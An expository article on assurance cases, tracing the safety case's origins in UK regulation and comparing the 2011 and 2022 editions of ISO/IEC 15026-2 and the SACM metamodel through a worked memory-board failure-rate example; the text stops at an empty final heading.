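# ISO/IEC 15026-2 and the assurance case: how the safety case was extended to any property of a system

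## From safety cases to assurance cases

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The system may be an oil platform, a signalling network, software or a set of operating procedures. Whoever builds or runs the system normally writes the case, and a regulator normally reads it. An assurance case makes the same kind of argument for any property that people need from a system, such as security, reliability or accuracy. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 has covered assurance cases since 2011, and a new edition replaced the first in 2022.

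The definition of a safety case contains two limits, "safe enough" and "for a given use in a given environment". Despotou and Kelly explain why in *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability*. Nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the case has to be an argument that the level of risk is tolerable. Almost any system becomes unsafe if somebody uses it wrongly, so the case has to define the context before the argument starts.

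### From detailed rules to goals

Until the mid-1970s, British law on workplace safety consisted largely of specific standards for particular processes. Mike Esbester describes the result as a confusing mass of legislation, which dated quickly as technologies changed. There were too few inspectors to cover every workplace, and by 1970 about five million people had no protection from any regulation. A committee under Lord Robens investigated, and its 1972 report formed the basis of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The Act's general duty requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", but leaves the method open. An employer therefore needs reasons for thinking the work safe enough, whereas compliance with a specific standard might only require measuring the thickness of a guard. In *Assurance Cases Past, Present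 and Future*, a presentation from the safety consultancy Adelard, Stroud (2026) attributes the development of safety cases to this need for justifying evidence.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the old regime as a single set of rigid regulations that inspectors enforced on all installations. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea caught fire, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended a different approach, and the resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. They required operators of fixed platforms and owners of mobile rigs to submit a safety case for each installation, demonstrating that they had adequate systems for managing health and safety and that they had reduced, or would reduce, the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest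 level reasonably practicable. After a transitional period that ended on 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation without an accepted case.

The Health and Safety Executive, in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), found broad support among managers and evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The risk figures came from a limited number of the safety cases themselves, so they are weak evidence about the effect of writing safety cases. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, while most of the others credited the Cullen report. Managers also complained of paperwork, and one objected to writing separate cases for installations of identical design. *Safety Cases*,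 a 2020 review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, still found little serious research on whether the effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The method that engineers extended to other properties therefore rested more on experience and plausible reasoning than on measured results.

Accounts of the safety case's origin differ. Stroud traces the original concept to the Cullen report. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and its conceptual basis to work at the University of York and Adelard in the 1990s. These accounts probably date different things, since a practice can exist in one industry for decades before an inquiry makes it widely known and researchers develop a theory of it. By 1998 the requirement had spread to several fields. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* listed military systems, offshore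 oil, rail transport and the nuclear industry among those that required explicit safety cases.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most early safety cases were reports in ordinary prose, which tended to make the reasoning hard for assessors to find. In the interview *Assurance Cases*, Weinstock and Miller discuss an assessor at the US Food and Drug Administration who has about 90 days to approve or reject a medical device and far more evidence than anyone could read in that time. An argument that links the evidence to the claims lets the assessor choose which parts to examine and understand why they matter.

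Safety engineers took the structure of such an argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 work dealt with reasoning in general, including legal and scientific reasoning. An example from the US National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) shows the parts. The *claim* is the assertion by the makers of a radiation device that its beam will never exceed a certain intensity. The *grounds* are the facts offered in support, here the results of extensive tests on a mechanical interlock that limits the beam. The *warrant* is the reason those facts support the claim, here that an interlock which has held across the whole operating range in testing will also hold in service. The *backing* is the support for the warrant, perhaps an account of how the mechanism wears and how closely the tests matched real use.

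In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra map this scheme onto the two notations in common use. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which Adelard developed, keeps Toulmin's claim, renames the grounds "evidence", and combines warrant and backing into "argument". Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly developed at York, draws the case as a diagram. Its "goals" correspond to claims. "Strategies" explain how each goal breaks down into smaller goals, until the smallest each rest directly on a "solution", a reference to evidence. Other symbols hold the context, assumptions and justifications. In the radiation example, a GSN diagram would put the intensity limit at the top, the reliance on the interlock below it as a strategy, and the test records at the bottom.

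Neither notation ensures that an argument is good. Bishop and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument: deterministic ones, such as a formal proof or an exhaustive test; probabilistic ones, which use statistics to establish a failure rate; and qualitative ones, which appeal to staff experience or compliance with quality standards. They prefer them in that order, other things being equal, but a diagram looks much the same whichever kind it contains.

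### Other properties

Cases for properties other than safety existed before anyone had a general theory of them. The British Defence Standard 00-40 required a reasoned argument that a system met its reliability and maintainability requirements. ITSEC, the European criteria for evaluating computer security, required an explanation of why a system had reached its security level. Despotou and Kelly read this as an implicit demand for a security case.

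Three papers discussed the general idea in 2004. Bishop and colleagues wrote that their type of argumentation was "not specific to safety alone" and proposed "assurance cases" as the name for the general form. They had already developed a software reliability case, which the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO had adopted as a requirement, and they were researching security cases for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. They also used the name "dependability case" for a case that covered several attributes. Dependability is the collective term for safety, security, availability, reliability, integrity and similar attributes.

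In *Dependability Cases*, Weinstock, Goodenough and Hudak (2004) tried GSN on a problem with no safety claim. NASA had a method for checking the clock of a low-orbiting satellite against an atomic clock on the ground, with a required accuracy of five microseconds. The top claim of their case was about the accuracy of the computed time, and the rest covered the possible sources of error: delays in the equipment, delays due to distance, the calculation itself, and the matching of each outgoing signal with its reply.

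Some of the evidence was simple algebra. Suppose the ground station sends a signal at time t1 and receives the reply at t3, and the signal takes tF to travel out and tR to travel back. Leaving equipment delays aside, t3 = t1 + tF + tR. The method puts the moment at which the satellite read its clock at

t2 = (t1 + t3)/2 + (tF − tR)/2,

and substituting for t3 gives t2 = t1 + tF, the moment the signal arrived, as it should. Writing the case also exposed a gap. NASA's user guide contained nothing on how anyone could check independently that the measured equipment delays were right.

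Weinstock and colleagues acknowledge two problems. First, the case implies that its list of error sources is complete, but nothing in its structure proves this. They suggest borrowing from fault-tree analysis, a systematic search for the ways things can go wrong. Second, safety cases are expensive, and a case that covers more properties will cost more, so they propose treating the critical properties in depth and the rest in less detail.

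The National Research Council then gave the dependability case official weight in the United States. Its committee wanted developers to argue that the required properties would hold, given the system as built and stated assumptions about its environment. Different properties could carry different levels of assurance. For a railway signal, a false "stop" might be tolerable once in 10,000 hours because it only delays a train, but a false "go" only once in 100 million hours. The broader name, "assurance case", was the one that lasted, and Weinstock and Miller credit the renaming to the whole community working on such cases. Stroud's 2026 definition is Adelard's old definition of a safety case with "dependable" in place of "safe".

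### The argument for generalizing

Extending the safety case to other properties relies first on the premise that nothing in its form is specific to safety, and this premise is well supported. Toulmin did not design his argument scheme for safety, and safety engineers were already writing what were in effect assurance cases, because their safety cases covered many other properties. Bishop and colleagues check a safety system against eleven attributes, including accuracy, timeliness, availability and security, and treat each as relevant to safety only where the application makes it so. Engineers can judge whether an off-the-shelf sensor is safe only within a particular system, so a case for the sensor alone has to claim something else, such as that it meets its published specification.

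The second premise is that any property that can be stated as a true-or-false claim can be the top claim of such a case. The logic is hard to dispute, but finding a suitable claim can take a good deal of work. Weinstock and colleagues note that "the system is dependable" is useless as a top claim until a requirements document defines "dependable" for that system. Even a precise claim can be the wrong one. The National Research Council gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were compressed, which engineers had assumed would show that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust engaged, then overran the runway. The software met its specification, but the property that mattered was that reverse thrust should be unavailable only in the air.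 A case with that as its top claim might have exposed the faulty assumption.

The proponents conclude from these premises that one structure can serve every property. This follows in the sense that each property can have a case of the same form, but the evidence does not carry over as easily. A safety argument typically rests on hazard analysis, a reliability argument on testing and statistical models, and a maintainability argument partly on expert opinion, while a security argument must account for attackers. A stronger reading of the conclusion is that one case can show that a system has all the required properties together. Weinstock and colleagues recommend showing that a system meets each dependability requirement individually and then that it meets them collectively, but their satellite example covers only clock accuracy, so it does not reach the second step.

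### When properties conflict

Despotou and Kelly address that second step by explaining why the obvious GSN diagram for a dependability case fails. The diagram has "system acceptably dependable" at the top and, beneath it, separate goals for acceptably safe, acceptably secure and acceptably fast. But these properties depend on one another, and improving one can damage another. Availability and safety commonly conflict, for instance in civil aviation. They could also conflict in the radiation device, where an interlock that trips at the slightest deviation would make an overdose less likely but interrupt more treatments. Some conflicts are visible in the specification as contradictory requirements, while others emerge only in design, when a solution that satisfies one property compromises another. Engineers also have no common scale for settling these conflicts, since they express safety as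 risk and reliability as, for example, mean time to failure.

The simple diagram is partly justified. If sound arguments show that the same configuration of a system is acceptably safe, secure and fast, then it is all of these, and there is nothing left to prove. The arguments may not be about the same configuration, however. A safety team could test the device with a strict interlock setting while an availability team tests it with a loose one. Each could produce a sound argument, though no single machine would have both properties.

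The word "acceptably" causes a deeper difficulty. Despotou and Kelly observe that defining acceptable dependability does not set a target for each property, and that engineers have to set each target while considering the others. They compare this to the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, under which engineers already trade safety against cost. Because the targets depend on one another, changing the argument for one property may undermine the arguments for the rest.

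They propose dividing the case into modules, a technique safety engineers already used for large systems such as avionics. Each property has its own module, with an interface that lists its objectives, evidence, assumed context and dependencies on other modules. "Contracts" record how the engineers resolved those dependencies. Every module refers to a separate trade-off argument, which justifies the chosen compromise. Modules can also support one another, for example when an argument about reliability strengthens one about safety.

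This means the trade-off argument has to justify more, so Despotou and Kelly look at ways to make one. In the Analytical Hierarchy Process, stakeholders compare objectives in pairs, score their relative importance on a scale from 1 to 9, and derive a weight for each. The method doesn't record the reasons for the scores, and it assumes that the objectives are independent, when the objection is that they are not. Despotou and Kelly prefer the Architectural Trade-off Analysis Method, in which stakeholders describe scenarios of use and judge designs against them, because it records the rationale. A companion method adds costs and benefits.

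The proposal makes conflicts visible and gives a reviewer somewhere to look for the reasons, but it does not settle whose priorities should count. The preferred method measures a design by its "utility", which the stakeholders judge subjectively, so an airline and its passengers could accept the same evidence and still want different compromises. Despotou and Kelly outlined the modular structure without a worked system, and acknowledged that dependability cases needed substantial work to become as mature as safety cases. Sixteen years later Habli and colleagues still regarded the wider adoption of modular safety cases as an open question.

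## What ISO/IEC 15026-2 requires

ISO/IEC 15026-2 is the second part of a four-part series on the assurance of systems and software, and it deals with the structure of the assurance case. Part 1 defines the vocabulary. Part 3 covers integrity levels, which are degrees of confidence that a system meets a claim about reducing risk. Part 4 gives guidance on assurance throughout a system's life.

The first edition of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), set minimum requirements for the "structure and contents" of an assurance case. Its replacement, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets requirements for "structure terminology". Both editions apply to any property of a system, leave the choice of notation open and place no requirements on the quality of a case's contents. They differ in how much a writer must put into a case, and above all in which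 reasons the writer must give. An example claim from clause 5.3.3 of the 2022 edition is enough to show the difference: the failure rate of a memory board is less than 10⁻³ failures per year.

### What a claim has to contain

The 2011 edition divides a case into five components: claims, arguments, evidence, justifications and assumptions (clause 6.2). A claim is a true-or-false statement, and clause 6.3.2 lists four things that every claim must contain:

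- a property
- limits on the value of that property
- limits on the uncertainty about whether the value meets those limits
- limits on the conditions under which the claim applies

The memory-board claim specifies a property, the failure rate, and a limit on its value, but not the level of confidence or the operating conditions. The 2022 edition uses the claim only to illustrate a limit on value, so it doesn't need those details there, but a case under the 2011 edition does. A fuller version would be: "With 95% confidence, the failure rate of memory board M is below 10⁻³ per year during its first five years of service, at temperatures up to 40 °C."

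Clause 6.3.2 makes the five-year duration optional but requires the name of the model, because a claim that covers only some products or versions has to identify them. The writer must also include any consequences or risks relevant to the claim.

### From evidence to claim

If the manufacturer runs 3,000 of these boards for a year at temperatures up to 40 °C and logs no failures, the log is the evidence. Clause 6.5 requires evidence to contain tangible data or information, and to come with a definition, a scope of applicability and an account of its uncertainty, including the reliability of its source. The scope here is one model, one temperature range and one year. The uncertainty includes the chance that a technician missed a failure.

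The argument is the calculation that leads from the log to the claim. If boards fail independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability that T board-years pass without a failure is e^(−λT). Boards that did not meet the claim would have a λ of at least 0.001, so their chance of getting through the test without a failure would be at most e^(−0.001T). For 95% confidence that chance must be no more than 1 in 20, which gives

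T = ln 20 / 0.001 ≈ 2,996 board-years.

The 3,000 board-years in the log are just enough. A single failure would have raised the requirement to about 4,744 board-years. The 95% confidence level means that boards with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

The calculation treats 3,000 boards running for one year as equivalent to 600 boards running for five. This is valid only if the failure rate does not change with age, and the log contains nothing about the second year. Clause 6.3.3 requires that the components beneath a claim together cover all the conditions and any duration the claim specifies, so an assumption has to cover years two to five.

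Clause 6.6.2 treats assumptions differently according to their origin. Some follow from the claim's own conditions. For example, the writer can assume that the board stays at or below 40 °C, because the claim does not apply to hotter boards. Others come from the method of argument, such as the alternatives in a proof by cases. The 2011 edition gives both kinds zero uncertainty. A constant failure rate, by contrast, is a claim about the world that the evidence does not fully support, so the writer has to give a reason for it and indicate the basis for estimating its uncertainty. Records of an older board whose failure rate stayed level for five years might provide both. Clause 6.6.3 requires the writer to attach any such partial evidence, including evidence against the assumption.

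Clause 6.2 also sets rules for how the components may support one another. Every argument needs at least one claim, assumption or piece of evidence to support it. Every claim needs support either from exactly one argument or directly from other claims, assumptions or evidence. One argument cannot directly support another; there has to be a claim between them.

No part of an assurance case may support itself, directly or indirectly. For example, the manufacturer could not dismiss a suspicious log entry on the grounds that these boards hardly ever fail, and then use the corrected log to show that they hardly ever fail. The same evidence may support more than one claim, however, so the log could also support a claim about how often the boards lose data.

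### The two justifications

The 2011 edition uses "justification" in two senses. One is the reason for choosing the top-level claim, which clause 6.3.4 requires. For the memory board, the reason might be that a failed board stops its controller and that the customer has agreed to tolerate one such stoppage in a thousand board-years. According to a note to the clause, this justification helps stakeholders communicate about risk and records what they agreed.

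A written reason of this kind might not have prevented the Airbus accident at Warsaw, but it would have given reviewers something definite to dispute. Reviewers of the memory board might ask whether a board that silently corrupts data would do more harm than one that stops. If so, a low rate of stoppages is irrelevant.

Clause 6.4.2 requires a justification for "the validity or merit" of an argument's method of reasoning. In the example above, the manufacturer must justify using this type of calculation to derive the claim from the log. It might write that the formula is exact for independent failures at a constant rate, and that independence is plausible because the test boards came from many production batches. If all 3,000 boards had come from one unusually good batch, a reviewer could accept every entry in the log and still reject the method.

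This second requirement can be avoided, because only arguments need a justified method and the rules of support allow a claim to rest directly on evidence. The manufacturer could attach the log to the claim and leave out the calculation, and would then have no method to justify. The case would be worse, but clause 6.2 permits its structure.

### A case as a quadruple

Clause 6.2 includes a figure that defines an assurance case mathematically. The figure is informative, meaning that it explains the standard without adding requirements. It defines a case as a quadruple (c, j, es, g), where c is a claim, j is a justification of c, es is a set of evidence and g is an argument that assures c using es. In slightly simplified notation, the set A of all assurance cases and the set E of all evidence are

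A = {(c, j, es, g) : c ∈ C, j ∈ J(c), es a finite subset of E, g ∈ G(c, es)}

E = F + D + O + C + A

Here C is the set of claims, J(c) the set of justifications for choosing c, and G(c, es) the set of arguments from es to c. F, D and O are the sets of facts, data and objects, and a plus sign denotes a union in which each member is marked with the set it came from.

The A in the second line means that an assurance case can itself be evidence in a larger one. The definitions are recursive but not circular, because a writer can start with facts and data, build small cases on them, and then use those cases as evidence. In the memory-board case, es contains the log and the bare claim that the failure rate is constant. If the manufacturer later wrote a separate case for the constant rate, using the older board's records, that case would replace the bare claim in es. The main argument would then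 use only the new case's conclusion.

The figure covers only the first of the two justifications. J depends on the claim alone, so j can justify the manufacturer's choice of a failure rate of 10⁻³ but not the method of calculation. A justification of the method would have to go inside g, and the figure has no separate place for it.

The figure also departs from the binding text in other ways. It gives every nested case its own j, whereas clause 6.3.4 requires a reason only for top-level claims. It describes an assumption as a claim without a reason for its truth, but clause 6.6.1 requires an assumption to come with a reason. Read literally, the equations allow a claim to be its own evidence, since es may contain any claim, including c. Clause 6.2 excludes this by banning self-support. The figure is a useful sketch of how cases nest, but anyone checking a case should work from the clauses.

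### The record of 2022

The core of the 2022 edition is a formal definition of an assurance case. It uses two ideas from programming, the type (a set of possible values) and the record (a group of named fields). Clause 5.2 defines an assurance case as a record with three fields. The main field holds a supported claim, the evidence field holds a set of evidence items, and the report field holds a narrative introduction. Clause 5.3 describes the types that writers use to build the contents of these fields.

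**Context** is a list that can include definitions of terms, references to documents about the system, and "basic assumptions", which the assurance cases in a particular field share, much as proofs in a branch of mathematics share axioms.

**Evidence** is a record with four fields: the artefact, its scope of applicability, its uncertainty and its associated assumptions. The artefact can be a design description, a test report, a law, a standard or a scientific document on established theory. This is close to the 2011 list, except that the assumptions now have a field within the evidence item.

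Part 2 uses Part 1's definition of a **claim**. Clause 5.3.3 refers to clause 3.1.4 of Part 1's 2019 edition, which is now out of date. In the current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the definition is in clause 3.1.10, with a note listing what a claim "potentially contains". The list includes the four things that the 2011 edition of Part 2 required a claim to contain.

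An **inference** is a step that derives one claim from a list of others, the premises, in a given context. It may be a general rule of logic or specific to the case. The standard also allows "obvious" inferences, which a writer can use when readers should agree that the step is obvious.

**Supported claims** and **arguments** are defined in terms of each other (clause 5.3.5):

- A supported claim consists of a claim, an argument for it and a list of contexts, which may be empty.
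- An argument is either a placeholder, which the standard calls an undeveloped argument, or a list of contexts together with one of two things: an inference from other supported claims, or a reference to an evidence item.

Any case that still contains a placeholder is incomplete. In a complete case, every chain of premises ends in a reference to evidence rather than another claim, which makes it harder for a claim to support itself. The 2011 rules also allowed one claim to support another without an argument. The definition now rules this out by making every step between claims an inference.

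The **narrative introduction** states the goal, which corresponds to the top-level claim. Its contents make up the "assurance case report", with an index that readers can use to assemble the full argument and evidence. It also maps the case to the structure in clause 5 and records how the case meets the standard's requirements. The mapping matters because a manufacturer may have drawn the case in CAE or GSN, whose terms differ from the standard's. An annex to the 2022 edition compares the standard's terms with those of CAE, GSN and the metamodel SACM.

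The 2022 edition keeps the mapping and the records from the 2011 edition but drops the clause on conformance. Under the 2011 edition, a case conformed if it met clauses 6 and 7, and it had to name whoever asserted that it conformed. Clause 7.2 also let a writer omit required contents by documenting a reason. The corresponding list in clause 4.2 of the 2022 edition contains neither provision.

### The memory board in both editions

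The manufacturer's case fits the new record with some rearrangement.

| Part of the case | 2011 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10⁻³ per year, with its confidence, duration and conditions | Top-level claim | Claim in the main field, matched by the goal in the report field |
| Log of 3,000 boards for one year | Evidence | Evidence item in the evidence field; the main field refers to it |
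| Failure rate constant for five years | Assumption, with a reason and a basis for its uncertainty | Basic assumption in a context, or a premise with its own evidence |
| Calculation from zero failures | Argument | Inference |
| Why the customer needs this failure rate | Required justification of the claim | No type of its own; a context can refer to a document that explains it |
| Why the calculation is suitable | Required justification of the method | Optional, in a context |

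The 2011 edition allowed one argument to lead directly from the log to the failure rate. In the 2022 edition, an inference takes only supported claims as premises, so the writer must first claim that 3,000 boards ran for a year without failing and support the claim by citing the log. The writer then calculates the failure rate from that claim. This lets a reviewer question whether the log is accurate without re-examining the statistics.

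If engineers in the field commonly take a constant failure rate for granted, the manufacturer can list it as a basic assumption, for which clause 5.3.1 requires no reason or estimate of uncertainty. The manufacturer can instead make it a second premise, support it with the older board's records, and state the limited scope of those records. A premise is better here, because four of the claim's five years depend on the failure rate being constant.

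Either way, the case should change as experience accumulates. Clause 4.1 of the 2022 edition recommends starting a case at the earliest stage of a system's life and maintaining it through the last, and notes that operation can produce useful new evidence. After five years, the manufacturer could replace the assumption with failure records from the boards in service. If it changed chip suppliers in the meantime, the original log might no longer apply.

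### From "shall" to "may"

The last two rows of the table show the largest change. Justification was one of the five components in 2011 but is not among the types in 2022. Only one sentence on justifying the method remains, in clause 5.3.4, under which justifications for inferences "may be given in a context". In ISO standards "shall" marks a requirement and "may" a permission, so justifying the method, once required, is now optional. A context is also an awkward place for a justification, because it can hold only definitions, basic assumptions and references to documents. The manufacturer would probably have to put its reasons for the calculation in a separate report and refer to that.

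The reason for choosing the top-level claim also no longer has its own type. According to a note in clause 4.1, the claim may come from stakeholders' requirements, an approval authority or reasons internal to the system, but the note doesn't require the writer to record which. A context can refer to the requirements specification, where a reader might find the reason.

The looser rule in the 2022 edition may spare writers a good deal of filler, since an inference that applies a rule of logic hardly needs a defence. But many inferences are neither logical rules nor obvious, and clause 4.1 lists the validity of inferences as a source of uncertainty in a case. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) adopts the standard's definition of inference and still treats the justification as essential, because confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence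 in both the premises and the justification, and without a stated justification the conclusion's validity is undefined. The memory board example supports this view. Two reviewers could agree on the log and the arithmetic and still disagree about the failure rate because one doubts that the boards fail independently. The 2011 edition required the manufacturer to address the merit of its method, while the 2022 edition allows it to leave the reviewers to raise the question.

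The idea remains in the revision of Part 1 that ISO published in December 2025. Clause 6.2, in the material intended for users of Part 2, is entitled "Justification of method of reasoning". But that edition covers vocabulary and concepts, so the clause does not restore the requirement that Part 2 dropped.

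## How SACM represents an assurance case

The 2022 edition leaves the notation open, so the memory-board manufacturer could draw its case in GSN while its customer uses software designed for CAE. The customer could read the diagram, but somebody would have to redraw it by hand before the software could use it. A case written in prose is even harder for software to use, because a program can search a report for words but cannot reliably tell a claim from the evidence for it. Neither the diagram nor the prose is dependably linked to the design models that engineers keep in other tools, so a design can change without anyone noticing that the argument no longer fits. Wei, Kelly and Dai still described building assurance cases as manual, lengthy and informal in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019).

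The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a common data model for assurance cases. The Object Management Group (OMG), the standards consortium behind the widely used software and systems diagramming language UML, publishes it. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) gives two purposes: to let engineering tools incorporate assurance cases, and to help suppliers exchange information with buyers and operators exchange it with regulators.

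A metamodel defines the kinds of element that a model may contain and how they may connect. A metamodel for railway maps might have two classes, Station and Line, and a rule that every line joins at least two stations. A program could use it to reject a map that has a line with only one station, but the program would accept a map that follows the rule even if the railway does not exist. SACM provides such classes and rules for claims, evidence and the links between them.

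### From two metamodels to one

OMG started with separate metamodels for evidence and for arguments, and combined them as SACM 1.0 in January 2013. The two fitted together badly. Emmet (2011) had already reported in *Integration Issue* that they handled counter-arguments and counter-evidence inconsistently. OMG drafted an integrated metamodel at a meeting in Berlin in 2013, but the changes were too large for a minor release. It deferred Emmet's issue because a fix would have damaged compatibility with version 1.0, and published a more modest version 1.1 in June 2015.

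The redesign came with version 2.0 in March 2018. Version 2.3, from October 2023, is the latest formal version and the one OMG tells developers to follow for compliance. It added a UML profile, an extension that lets UML tools work with SACM's concepts. A beta of version 2.4 appeared in September 2026.

### The parts of a case

In version 2.3 the outermost container is an AssuranceCasePackage. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Packages*, it can hold three kinds of smaller package. An ArgumentPackage contains claims and the links between them. An ArtifactPackage describes the evidence and can record the activity that produced a document, the technique used and the people involved. A TerminologyPackage defines the terms that the other packages use.

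The author of a Claim gives it one of six statuses, which OMG defines roughly as follows:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| asserted | The author puts the claim forward and should support it (the default) |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to supply further support |
| assumed | The author relies on the claim without supporting it |
| axiomatic | The author declares the claim true, with no further argument needed |
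| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim |
| asCited | The claim cites another claim and takes its status from it |

Links are themselves elements, each with one or more sources and a single target. An AssertedInference link runs from premises to a conclusion. An AssertedEvidence link runs from an ArtifactReference, a pointer to a document or other artifact, to the claim that the artifact supports. An AssertedContext link connects a claim to the information needed to interpret it. Any link can have an ArgumentReasoning element that explains why the step works, and an isCounter field that, when true, changes the link from support to opposition.

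OMG classes these links, like claims, as assertions, because an author who connects a log to a claim is asserting that the log supports it, and may be wrong. A link can therefore have its own status, and other claims can support or attack it. An ArgumentReasoning element can also refer to a separate argument for the step, so SACM can represent what Toulmin called the backing as well as the warrant.

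### The memory board in SACM

The manufacturer's case needs about a dozen elements. The labels are only for convenience.

| Label | Class | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Artifact | The log of 3,000 boards for one year; the customer's requirements document |
| R1, R2 | ArtifactReference | Pointers to A1 and A2 |
| C1 | Claim, asserted | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 10⁻³ per year for the first five years at up to 40 °C |
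| C2 | Claim, asserted | 3,000 boards ran for a year at up to 40 °C without a failure |
| C3 | Claim, assumed | The failure rate stays constant for five years |
| E1 | AssertedEvidence | From R1 to C2 |
| I1 | AssertedInference | From C2 and C3 to C1 |
| G1 | ArgumentReasoning | The zero-failure calculation and why it suits these boards, attached to I1 |
| X1 | AssertedContext | From R2 to C1 |

In OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, "assumed" is meant for a claim that the author deliberately leaves without any support. If the manufacturer attaches the older board's failure records to C3, its status should change from "assumed" to "asserted". A reviewer who searches the file for assumptions will then miss C3, even though the records support it only in part. Under the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 15026-2, C3 would still be an assumption.

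Suppose a reviewer doubts that the boards came from many production batches. The reviewer adds a claim, D1, "All the test boards came from one batch", and an AssertedInference from D1 to I1 with isCounter set to true. This counter-argument means that the conclusion doesn't follow for boards from other batches, even if the log is accurate and the failure rate is constant. If it targeted C1 instead, it would mean that the failure rate is too high, which the reviewer doesn't know. If it targeted E1, it would mean that the log doesn't support C2.

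If the manufacturer has production records showing many batches, it can attach them to D1 as counter-evidence and mark D1 "defeated". The doubt and the answer both stay in the file, where a later reviewer can check them. If the manufacturer has no such records, it should mark I1 "defeated" instead. C1 then has no support left, but the definitions of these classes don't change its status automatically, so a person has to change it or a tool has to apply its own rule.

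### Linking one case to another

If the manufacturer wants its chip supplier to help with C3, it can mark C3 "needsSupport" and ask for the relevant part of the supplier's assurance case. The supplier may not want to disclose the rest, so SACM lets it publish an ArgumentPackageInterface that cites only selected claims, such as the claim that the chips' failure rate stays constant for five years. The claim in the interface has the status "asCited", so it counts as defeated if the supplier later marks the original "defeated".

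The manufacturer then connects the two cases with an ArgumentPackageBinding, a package that contains an argument linking claims from different packages. A board also has solder joints and connectors, so the manufacturer would have to argue in the binding that these hardly ever fail, or that their failure rate is also constant.

Despotou and Kelly proposed modules, interfaces and contracts for much the same purpose. SACM represents that structure as data, but engineers still have to write the argument inside the binding.

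### What changes in version 2.4

OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, an annex drafted for the new version, describes the conversion as fairly straightforward. The conversion removes two kinds of link between artifacts, replaces the separate kinds of binding with a single BindingPackage, and tightens the rules on which packages may contain which others.

Version 2.4 shortens the status list to "asserted", "assumed" and "axiomatic", the change that most affects the memory-board case. OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, the working list of 59 issues for the revision, explains that "defeated" and "asCited" are separate ideas that do not belong in the same list. In version 2.3, marking C3 "defeated" erases the record that it was an assumption. Version 2.4 makes defeat a separate property, so C3 can be both assumed and defeated.

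The draft text in OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* also gives inferences a more definite meaning. An undefeated source makes its target undefeated in an ordinary inference and defeated in a counter-inference. Under this rule, D1 would defeat I1 unless somebody defeated D1. Read literally, though, the rule is contradictory when a claim has both an undefeated premise and an undefeated counter-argument, and people would still have to decide which one prevails.

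An optional part of the draft accommodates such disagreements by letting several assessors record conflicting judgements on one case, mark gaps and propose replacement elements. An assessor can also record whether a defeat rests on opinion (the default), the logic of the inferences or a stated rule. OMG's *Advanced Arguments* adds optional values for the strength of a claim and labels for kinds of inference, such as "necessary" or "sufficient".

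Much of the remaining work is to fit SACM into other engineering software. The goals in OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel 2.4 RTF Agenda* (2025) include a simpler model and a UML profile that other modelling tools can embed. The draft also allows links to elements in other models, so the manufacturer could connect its case to the board's design. A tool could then flag C1 for review when the design changes.

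### SACM and the 2022 edition

A writer can meet the 2022 edition's requirements for structure and terms in a paper document. SACM defines a machine-readable model and specifies much less about what a complete case must contain. Annex C of the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard compares the terms, but it is only informative, so it does not oblige anyone to use SACM. SACM version 2.3 came out a year after the 2022 edition but still cites the 2011 edition as a normative reference.

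The main terms correspond approximately like this:

| 2022 edition | SACM 2.3 | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Claim | Goal |
| Evidence item | Artifact, with an ArtifactReference | Evidence | Solution |
| Inference | AssertedInference, with optional ArgumentReasoning | Argument | Strategy and its links |
| Context | AssertedContext and its source | "Other" node | Context |

An undeveloped argument in the 2022 edition resembles a SACM claim marked "needsSupport". The 2022 edition requires a complete argument to end in evidence, while a SACM argument can also end in a claim marked "assumed" or "axiomatic". SACM can record counter-arguments, but the 2022 edition has no type for them.

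Both make the explanation of an inference optional. Wheeler points out in *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3* that SACM 2.3 also has a symbol for ArgumentReasoning but no clear rule for connecting it to an inference in a diagram. A tool that reads a line between them cannot determine whether the reasoning is a premise or an explanation of the step. For the memory board, this leaves the role of G1 unclear, and G1 contains the reasons a reviewer would most want to examine.

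Translating from GSN raises a similar difficulty. Version 2.3 refers readers to outside websites for the mappings from GSN and CAE. The draft for 2.4 includes them as OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, which turns a GSN justification into a claim with the status "axiomatic". This preserves the text but marks the writer's reasons as needing no further argument, even though they may be the weakest part of the case.

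### Evidence of use

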